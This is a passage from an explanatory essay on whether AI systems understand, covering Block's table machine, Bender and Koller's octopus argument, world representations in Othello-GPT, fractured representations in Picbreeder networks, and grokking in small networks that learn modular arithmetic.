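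Block had anticipated the objection from size. He was willing to consider a definition of intelligence that excluded machines whose storage or searching grew explosively, but he pointed out that such a definition concerns what goes on inside a machine, so adopting it would concede his point. Shieber agrees that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he claims that, given a modest assumption about physics, passing can show that a machine meets the internal condition.

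### What compression does and does not establish

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the table to respond to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. Aaronson supposes that nobody would exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with someone before deciding that they were conscious. A table of every such exchange would have up to 2 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, but it would be finite, so a program that passes the test must exist. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass has to argue that every such program would be impossibly large or slow. Language models make that hard to believe, since they can hold long conversations on almost any subject and still fit on an ordinary disk.

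Aaronson reports that, according to many of Searle's critics, a small program that did so well would have to contain representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and much else that we expect to find in a mind. He finds this extremely interesting because it would mean that a compact program has a mind while a table that gives identical answers does not. But he is reluctant to endorse such a weighty conclusion.

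His caution seems right. A program much smaller than the list of its correct answers has to use some regularity in them. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the converse point that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum. But a program's size does not determine which regularity it uses. The school method of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes around a million steps, and a method from 1962 that Levesque mentions takes about 57,000. Both methods fit on a page or two and give the same products.

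Compression is not the same as understanding either. Ordinary software can shrink a novel's text to less than half its size by exploiting repeated strings of letters, and nobody thinks it understands the plot. Even Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression requires more than compactness. The argument from size rules out a table, but many other mechanisms could produce the answers.

### Two scientists and a falling object

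People can disagree about which of two systems understands more even when they know what is inside both. Chen and colleagues imagine testing their table and formula for falling objects, which they call LOOK-UP and EQUATION. LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. The formula does worse because it ignores air resistance, which affected the real measurements in the table.

Dr Benchmark, one of two imaginary scientists, thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because performance is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks the scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands more because it represents how distance depends on time, which is at best implicit in LOOK-UP's table. They agree about the scores and about how both systems work, so further testing would not settle their disagreement.

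Dr Decode holds a model-based account, which says that understanding is having the right internal representations or algorithms. Its supporters have to say which ones are right, and whether a system that has them but does not use them still understands. Suppose brain scans showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person regularly misapplied it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understood the law.

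The alternative is an ability-based account. Turing's test counts as one if understanding amounts to passing it, and Chen and colleagues also trace the approach to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Supporters of an ability-based account need not agree with Dr Benchmark, because they could insist on a test with times missing from the table. But it is hard to know how far to generalize from the observed answers. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, does it understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum?

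Some philosophers hold that understanding also requires a certain kind of history. An AI therapist might learn about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, might be so similar that sessions with him would have left it in exactly the same state. If the therapist seems to understand only the Alex it met, the reason can't be its abilities or its internal state. History also complicates the comparison of LOOK-UP and EQUATION, because the table is directly connected to real falling objects, but Chen and colleagues don't say where the formula came from.

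Others hold that understanding requires experience. A girl of 13 may be able to define love, but her mother might still say that she doesn't understand it, because she has never felt it. But perhaps people need the experience only to form the right idea of love. The understanding would then consist of the idea, and the experience would be a way of getting it. Requiring experience also does not distinguish the table from the formula.

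These accounts disagree about which facts constitute understanding and which are only evidence for it. In Shieber's examples, coughing is evidence of a cold, whereas speaking Italian well constitutes fluency in Italian. Dr Decode treats a high score as evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, the right range of successes constitutes understanding, and looking inside the system is useful mainly for predicting how it will do on questions nobody has asked. Researchers who report a benchmark score often claim a much broader ability than the benchmark tests, so even they usually treat the score as evidence.

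### Two networks that draw the same skull

LOOK-UP and EQUATION give different answers to some questions, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks whose answers always match. Each network draws a single picture. It takes the position of one pixel, given by the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows all its answers at once. The researchers could also draw a picture for each neuron, one of the small calculating units that make up a network, by plotting its activity at every position.

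One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and received a new generation of variations. They had no fixed target, but someone eventually arrived at a picture of a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and they looked like a face before they looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then arranged the Picbreeder network in regular layers, which did not alter what it computed. They gave a second network of the same design random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, until it drew a skull that looks identical to the first.

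The two networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later layers build on it. A neuron can easily produce this symmetry by computing something like e^(−x²), which is about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Other neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, or to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show a disorderly patchwork. The two sides do not match until the final layer, as if the network had learned each half of the skull separately.

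The researchers also varied individual weights and redrew the picture each time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. The picture usually still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight caused distortions with no obvious meaning and almost always spoiled the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that showed both networks at their best, but they also published the complete set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

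They call the copy's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, in large models as well as small ones. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the method of adjusting the weights. When they used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to try to reproduce particular Picbreeder images, without people choosing along the way, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

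Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy might contain tidy features spread across many neurons, which looking at one neuron at a time would miss. They analysed combinations of neurons and moved all the weights together in random directions. The copy still looked disorderly, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. This makes such features less likely, though it cannot exclude every hidden form of order.

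Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, accepts the hypothesis and offers a possible explanation. Many different internal arrangements fit the same data equally well, and training that rewards only the fit does little to favor an orderly one. Thomas reports no experiments, so the paper adds no new evidence.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the networks agree at the pixels, but they also accept positions outside the frame. Nobody trained the copy to match the original there, so the two might differ. Second, the copy had only one picture to learn. It had no other skulls to show that skulls are generally symmetrical, so its treating the left and right sides as separate facts is not very surprising.

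This second point makes it hard to draw conclusions about large models, which are trained on enormous numbers of examples. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns symmetry as a single rule, but they leave this for future work. Their evidence from language models is mostly uneven performance. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in three out of three attempts it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 gets both right, but its correct answers do not show whether it has one general procedure for counting or separate procedures that now work for more kinds of object.

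In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words of a sentence. This failure might be a sign of fracture, but the tasks may not be equally hard, because a model replacing words in a sentence is also biased toward keeping the grammar correct. Such errors are at most suggestive, and their disappearance from newer models would not refute the hypothesis.

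### Three meanings of "behaviour"

Whether behaviour can reveal understanding depends partly on what "behaviour" means. Often it means the answers a system gave on a finite test. A table of answers can pass any such test if its makers guess the questions, and in the falling-object example a table got the higher score.

Block meant something much broader, which included every answer the system would give to every question, even those nobody will ever ask. No one can observe all of these answers, though Shieber's argument shows how a random sample can support conclusions about them. No table that could physically exist would do well enough in anything beyond a very short conversation. But two systems can give the same answers and still work differently inside. If the two skull networks agree on every input, an ability-based account that considers only their answers implies that they understand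 the picture equally well, while a model-based account leaves open that the Picbreeder network could understand it better.

A system's behaviour could also include how it changes when someone trains it further. EQUATION is much easier to adapt to the Moon than LOOK-UP. The skull experiments suggest a similar difference, since small changes to the Picbreeder network tend to produce other plausible skulls. Those experiments varied weights rather than training the networks, so a direct test would be to retrain both networks on a new task, as researchers have done with a model of planetary orbits. If the networks learned differently, someone with an ability-based account could prefer the Picbreeder one without looking inside either.

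Block could extend his machine to cover some of this. A judge might spend half an hour teaching it a new card game and the next half hour playing it, and the programmers would have included sensible moves for every game that anyone could explain in that time. The machine would appear to learn the game, although the programmers had written down each of its moves in advance.

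## What can be learned from text alone

A language model learns to produce its replies from a huge collection of text, whereas Block's programmers had to write down every reply in advance. Some researchers think that text alone can never teach a model what words mean. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), based on a thought experiment about an octopus.

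### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

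The octopus has little trouble with small talk, because its replies only have to fit the conversation. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but it has noticed that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similarly worded messages, so it sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes B meant something by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

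Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can evoke. Understanding e means recovering i, which often takes knowledge of the world as well as of the language. If someone says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

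The argument then has four premises:

- A language model's training data consist only of form.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
- Form alone does not contain enough information to recover this relation.
- A system that has not recovered it will eventually give itself away.

In support of the third premise, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub without showing it a program running, and then asking it what a program will output. They admit that this test is unfair, but their point is that the model lacks a kind of data that more programs would not supply. They add that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

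Later models have undermined the fourth premise. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a model from 2019, for help with the bear, and one answer suggested punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. When they prompted it with "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum. GPT-3, a text-trained model from the same year as their paper, could already do sums of that size, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

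Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence. This treats the octopus as something like Block's machine, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that recent findings about the inner workings of language models count against that view. Language models have also read the advice of many people who have met bears, whereas the octopus listened only to A and B. None of this refutes the first three premises, though. Someone who accepts them can say that newer models are better at passing for B but still don't know what a bear is.

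### Words with a history

One objection to the first premise is that the words in a text have histories, so they are more than bare form. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask us to imagine that ants' trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

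If Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with something Gödel did, then Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. This view of reference, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still say something false if they point to an elm and call it a beech.

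A language model trained on Luke's sentence gets the name "Peano" with the same history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's words could refer despite its lack of experience. Whether the name refers depends on whether the model belongs to a community that uses it for Peano, and they leave that question open. They compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to converse normally through the screen, most people would accept that he could write about Peano.

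Critics answer that Izzy has intentions and a language model may not. In Kripke's account, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this point to argue, against Mandelkern and Linzen, that externalism does not remove the need for the intention, since speakers may know nothing about a thing's nature and still intend to refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They accept that ants lack even this minimal intention, and they don't claim to know whether language models have it.

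Even if this reply succeeds, it shows little about understanding. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him, and the boy whose house burned down refers to the wiring when he repeats what his parent said. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish their question from Bender and Koller's, which was whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. A word could have the right connection to the world even if the model had learned nothing about that connection.

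### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny the second premise. They point out that "justice" has meaning but no obvious object to refer to, and that "perpetual motion machine" has meaning although no such machine is possible. Even for words for ordinary objects, reference does not seem to fix meaning. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or issue stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. You would recognise these as stamps even if you had never considered them before, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered.

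On this view, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role among other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill also use the example of F = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration. Someone who knows the equation can work out that it takes 6 newtons to accelerate 2 kilograms at 3 metres per second squared. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it still have meaning.

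Piantadosi and Hill think a model could learn these roles from text, because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. They also cite a text-trained model whose representations of colour words reproduced much of the geometry of colour space. In another study, language models needed only a few examples to match their representations with real colours. On this account, the octopus has learned part of the meaning of "coconut", but not the part about what coconuts look like. Similarly, people knew a good deal about water before they discovered that it was H₂O.

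This reply is closer to the view that understanding means grasping how the parts of a subject depend on one another. But much of the evidence shows only that models place related words near each other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally require more, including sensitivity to what follows from what. A system could place "stamp" close to "letter" without being able to infer that a letter without a stamp may not arrive. Piantadosi and Hill accept that researchers can't tell from the training data whether a model has the right relations, and have to examine its internal states.

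### What understanding is and how to detect it

A section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, separates two questions that the octopus story runs together. Its authors, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues, call the question of what understanding is "metaphysics" and the question of how anyone could detect it "epistemology". They describe three answers to the first:

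| View | What understanding a language consists of | What a test of behaviour can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Retrieving the right internal representations in response to words | Indirect evidence |
| Referentialism | Being in a position to know what would make sentences true | Indirect evidence |
| Pragmatism | Being disposed to use the language in the right way | A sample of the understanding itself |

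Internalism is a model-based account, and pragmatism is an ability-based one. Potts and colleagues read Bender and Koller as combining referentialism with pragmatism, because the octopus's inability to refer is supposed to affect what it says. But a system can meet one standard without meeting the other. If understanding requires reference or the right representations, an unsophisticated system might pass a test because the test has gaps, and a system that does understand might fail. GPT-3, for example, could produce a coherent answer or nonsense depending on how a person worded the question.

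Pragmatists have a simpler task in principle, but they have to agree on which uses of language count. Potts and colleagues observe that when a system beats the estimated human score on a test of understanding, researchers generally decide the test was flawed. This may mean that those researchers had internalism or referentialism in mind all along.

Potts and colleagues also change the story by sending pictures, sound and sensor readings down the cable. An octopus that could link these with words might learn what a coconut looks like. It might not get enough data, but they see no reason why it could not succeed in principle. They leave open whether learning such links would be enough for understanding.

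### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller had already accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other kinds of data. Their argument applies to systems trained only to predict text, which few of today's chatbots are. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes what a model learns in its first stage of training from what a finished product can do with further training, search tools and stored documents. Calling the product a "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021, ignores this difference. Lin adds that the phrase originally stood for a much broader criticism of large models, including where their data came from and what harm they could do.

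Training a model on captioned photographs weakens the first premise, because the captions pair words with something outside language. Chen and colleagues count tools and human feedback as further causal links to the world. For example, a person who rates a chatbot's description of a strawberry has usually seen strawberries.

Training by trial and feedback makes the biggest difference for programs. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model that writes programs, runs them and gets a reward when the output is correct receives exactly the data they said was missing. They made a similar concession about GitHub, where some code comes with tests that list the expected output for a given input, but they thought a learner would need a human developer's help to use the tests.

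For ordinary language, the change is less clear. A high rating shows that someone liked a model's reply, but not what that person meant by the question. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that training on human preferences mainly controls a model's output and does little to change its grasp of word meanings. He notes that the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree.

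Researchers have long disagreed about what models can learn from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described the field as split in their 2023 review of the debate. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

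Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, still doubts that the usual tests can settle such questions. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they too must assess understanding without relying on their subjects' own reports.

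### A network trained on lists of moves

One experiment comes close to putting a real system in the octopus's position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The records listed only the position of each move, such as "C4" or "H6". Othello-GPT was never given the rules or a picture of the board, or even told that there was a board.

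Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This copy's error rate on the test games was 0.02%. Memorising the training games could not explain that result, although different sequences of moves can sometimes lead to the same board.

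The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best simple probes, which add up weighted activity, were wrong about 20% of the time. More complex probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, while probes of the same kind on an untrained network were wrong about 25% of the time. The comparison with an untrained network matters because a complex probe might work out part of the board by itself.

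To see whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose that it is black's turn, C4 holds a black disc, D4 holds a white one and E4 is empty. Black can play E4 because this would trap the white disc. If the disc on D4 were black, E4 would be illegal unless it trapped discs along some other line. The researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a black disc on D4, let the network finish its calculation, and checked whether its predictions fitted the altered board.

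The predictions usually matched the altered board. If N moves were legal on that board, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games could not have contained these positions, so the network must have been applying something more general than remembered positions.

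The network therefore has a world model of the Othello board, meaning it uses an internal representation that preserves the board's structure.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The complex probes left unclear how the network stores the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which Nanda and colleagues call "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues had been looking for black and white, which are not the categories the network uses.

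In Othello, a black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" on the next turn, even if it hasn't changed. A simple probe for black discs would therefore have to match one pattern on odd turns and the opposite pattern on even turns, and it can't do both. When Nanda and colleagues trained simple probes to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. These categories suit the task because the legal moves in a position depend on whose turn it is.

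Interventions also became simpler. Li and colleagues had needed repeated small adjustments to change a disc, whereas Nanda and colleagues added a fixed pattern of activity for "mine" or "yours", and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also remove a disc by adding the pattern for "empty". The success of these interventions makes it much less likely that the board state came from the probes rather than the model.

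From about the middle of the game, however, Othello-GPT sometimes identifies all the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, and it does this more often as the game goes on. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough. Yet changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it was using both the board and a shortcut.

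### Many local rules

Even a network that uses a board could work out the position with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one general rule about trapped discs. The critics think Othello-GPT does this. One rule might be that if someone has just played C4, and D4 and E4 hold certain discs, then D4 changes hands. Other squares and directions would need their own rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to find individual neurons that encode such rules.

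Mitchell (2025) suggests in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* that a network's abilities may come from a large "bag of heuristics" instead of a world model like a person's. She accepts some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow subjects such as Othello, but thinks the evidence for abstract ones in large language models is weak. She also complains that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, and proposes asking what questions a particular world model should enable a system to answer.

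The local-rules reading is consistent with the probes and interventions, which show that the network works out the state of the board and uses it. The local rules concern how it works out that state. Othello's rule is also fairly local, since it concerns one line of discs at a time. A person can apply it to each line in turn, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers to work out the whole position, so it may need separate copies of the rule for different squares. Still, a collection of copies is less compact than a single rule, and the network might not adapt easily if someone changed the game. The 2025 study that included the model of planetary orbits also tested how Othello models adapt to new tasks.

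### From structure to meaning

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to any general claim that form can't reveal what lies behind it. The network recovered the state of the board from lists of moves that never show it. This also weakens Bender and Koller's Java example, because the network learned how moves change the board without seeing it change. But Othello is a much easier case than Java or English. Twenty million random games cover its few rules thoroughly, while people leave a great deal about the world unwritten.

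Bender and Koller could reply that the network has learned structure, not meaning. They already allowed that a system might learn the hidden grammar of sentences from form alone. Suppose people played the same game with coloured lamps instead of discs. The lists of moves would be identical, and so would a network trained on them, so nothing inside it could determine whether "C4" was about a disc or a lamp. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of the lists could determine this. Piantadosi and Hill could say that most of what "C4" means in the game is its role among the other moves, and that the network has learned that role.

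The experiment can't test whether a network could recover a communicative intent, because a computer chose the moves at random. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on about 112,000 championship games, in which the players were trying to win. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and its predictions depended on many squares that were irrelevant to whether a move was legal. This makes sense if it had learned something about strategy, but the players were not trying to communicate anything through their moves.

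## A small network that memorises sums and then learns the rule

Critics of the Othello experiments suspect that the network works out the board with many local rules instead of one general rule. A smaller network that learns to add is a clearer case. Researchers followed it as it went from stored answers to a general method, and then worked out the method from its weights.

They had to look inside because a network can get a perfect score on its training data by storing every answer. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and ships. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights until it classified every training image correctly, and it then classified up to 89% of new images correctly. Next they gave every training image a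 random label, so that a frog was as likely to be labelled "ship" as "frog", and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still matched every training label, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing.

The network can only have stored the random labels. It took only somewhat longer to train. In a larger experiment, a network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

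Large networks were able to fit randomly labelled training images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against an earlier account of why they generalise, which held that, despite their size, they can in effect represent only simple patterns. If that were true, they would have failed on those images. The same network can hold either a table of answers or something better, and its training score is the same in both cases.

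### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular arithmetic. This is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because only the remainder after dividing by 12, the modulus, counts. They gave the network each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 11 comes just before 12. They trained it on part of the complete table of answers and tested it on the rest.

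Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where 1 ÷ 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy on that half then rose and became nearly perfect at close to a million steps.

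Power and colleagues called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, where the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table made it take 40–50% longer to generalise. With much more data, the two scores rose nearly together.

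Grokking does not always happen. Power and colleagues' networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even from 95% of the table, and only memorised their training examples. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a network with 10.6 million weights on sums for 1.5 million steps. The network reached about 98% on the kinds of sums in its training data, but got all 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7 wrong.

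### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113) for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right, but it did badly on the test sums until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

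From the weights, the researchers found that the network gives every possible answer c a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. For numbers a and b and modulus p, the score is approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where Σ means adding up one term for each of a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and αₖ is the size of each term. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens for every k when c is the correct answer, because a + b − c is then either 0 or p.

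The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 illustrates this with a single frequency, k = 1, and a term of size 1. Each increase of 1 is then a turn of 360° ÷ 5 = 72°.

| Possible answer c | 3 + 4 − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504°, the same as 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432°, the same as 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360°, a full turn | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The answer 2 wins, and 7 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

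The network computes these scores using angles, rather than by first adding 3 and 4 in the ordinary way. Its first stage places each number on a circle, with 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The middle of the network combines these values using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the position of the combined angle, 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of 2. The last stage compares that position with the position of every possible answer.

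With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is only one short of 113. The other frequencies widen the gap. If all five terms had a size of 1, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

### Removing frequencies

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the network really works this way by altering its scores and internal activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the network's error sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they blocked the ten patterns of internal activity that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network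 did worse than guessing.

The same method revealed what had happened during training. Nanda and colleagues applied it to earlier versions of the network and found three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about epoch 1,400. The network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from about 1,400 to 9,400. The circular method grew gradually, and removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the answers on the training sums. The network still did badly on new sums.
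- **Cleanup**, from about 9,400 to 14,000. The stored answers faded and the score on new sums jumped.

The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual change. For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building a general method, but this didn't show in its accuracy, which stayed perfect on the old sums and poor on the new ones.

### Why the rule replaces the table

Nanda and colleagues attribute the network's continued change, after it already answers every training sum correctly, to weight decay. This common addition to training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights, so training can keep reducing the penalty after the errors have almost gone.

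Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, worked out how this favours the general method. Training rewards a network for giving correct answers high scores, and high scores normally take large weights. A mechanism is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the weights have to store each new sum, whereas the general method already covers it. With enough data, the network can reduce its total penalty by strengthening the general method and shrinking the weights that store memorised answers. The network still memorises first because memorising is quicker to learn.

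This explanation predicts a critical size of training set, below which memorising is more efficient. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a much smaller set of sums, it went back to memorising and lost its accuracy on the other sums. Near the critical size, they got a network that improved late but stopped at 83% accuracy, apparently using a mixture of both mechanisms.

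The strength of weight decay also affects whether and how soon the network generalises. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of addition modulo 97 at each of eight strengths. No runs generalised at a strength of 0.01. All ten did at 0.1, and at 1.0 all ten did so about six times sooner. Only three generalised at 2.0 and none at 5.0, presumably because the penalty was too heavy for the network to learn properly.

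Grokking may not require weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure, but Power and colleagues' famous run on division used none. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which generalisation is delayed even without weight decay. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay made little difference to image networks, which scored 89.05% on new photographs with it and 89.31% without.

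A lack of storage capacity doesn't explain the change either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that small transformers can store about 0.785 bits of random answers per weight. One answer modulo 113 takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the answers to Nanda and colleagues' training sums take about 26,000 bits. Their network had more than 200,000 weights. If Song and Ye's figure roughly applies to it, it could have stored the training answers about six times over.

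Song and Ye think that whether a network memorises first depends on how quickly it can memorise compared with how quickly it can learn the rule. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to store random answers, and how long they took to learn modular division. Small networks learned the rule sooner than they could have memorised the answers, so they generalised with no delay, even when they had room to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorise faster, so they memorised first and grokked later. Song and Ye used these times to predict that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in all ten runs.

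The delayed jump is weak evidence of understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui produced it in linear regression, which just fits a weighted sum to data (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it in networks trained on images and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic (*Omnigrok*, 2022). The addition network is interesting because of the method researchers found inside it, and it would be just as interesting if it had learned that method at once.

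### Measuring the change in complexity

If the network replaces a table with a rule, it should get simpler. One way to measure this is to compress its weights and see how small the file becomes. But the weights contain a lot of random detail left over from the start of training, which takes up space but does nothing.

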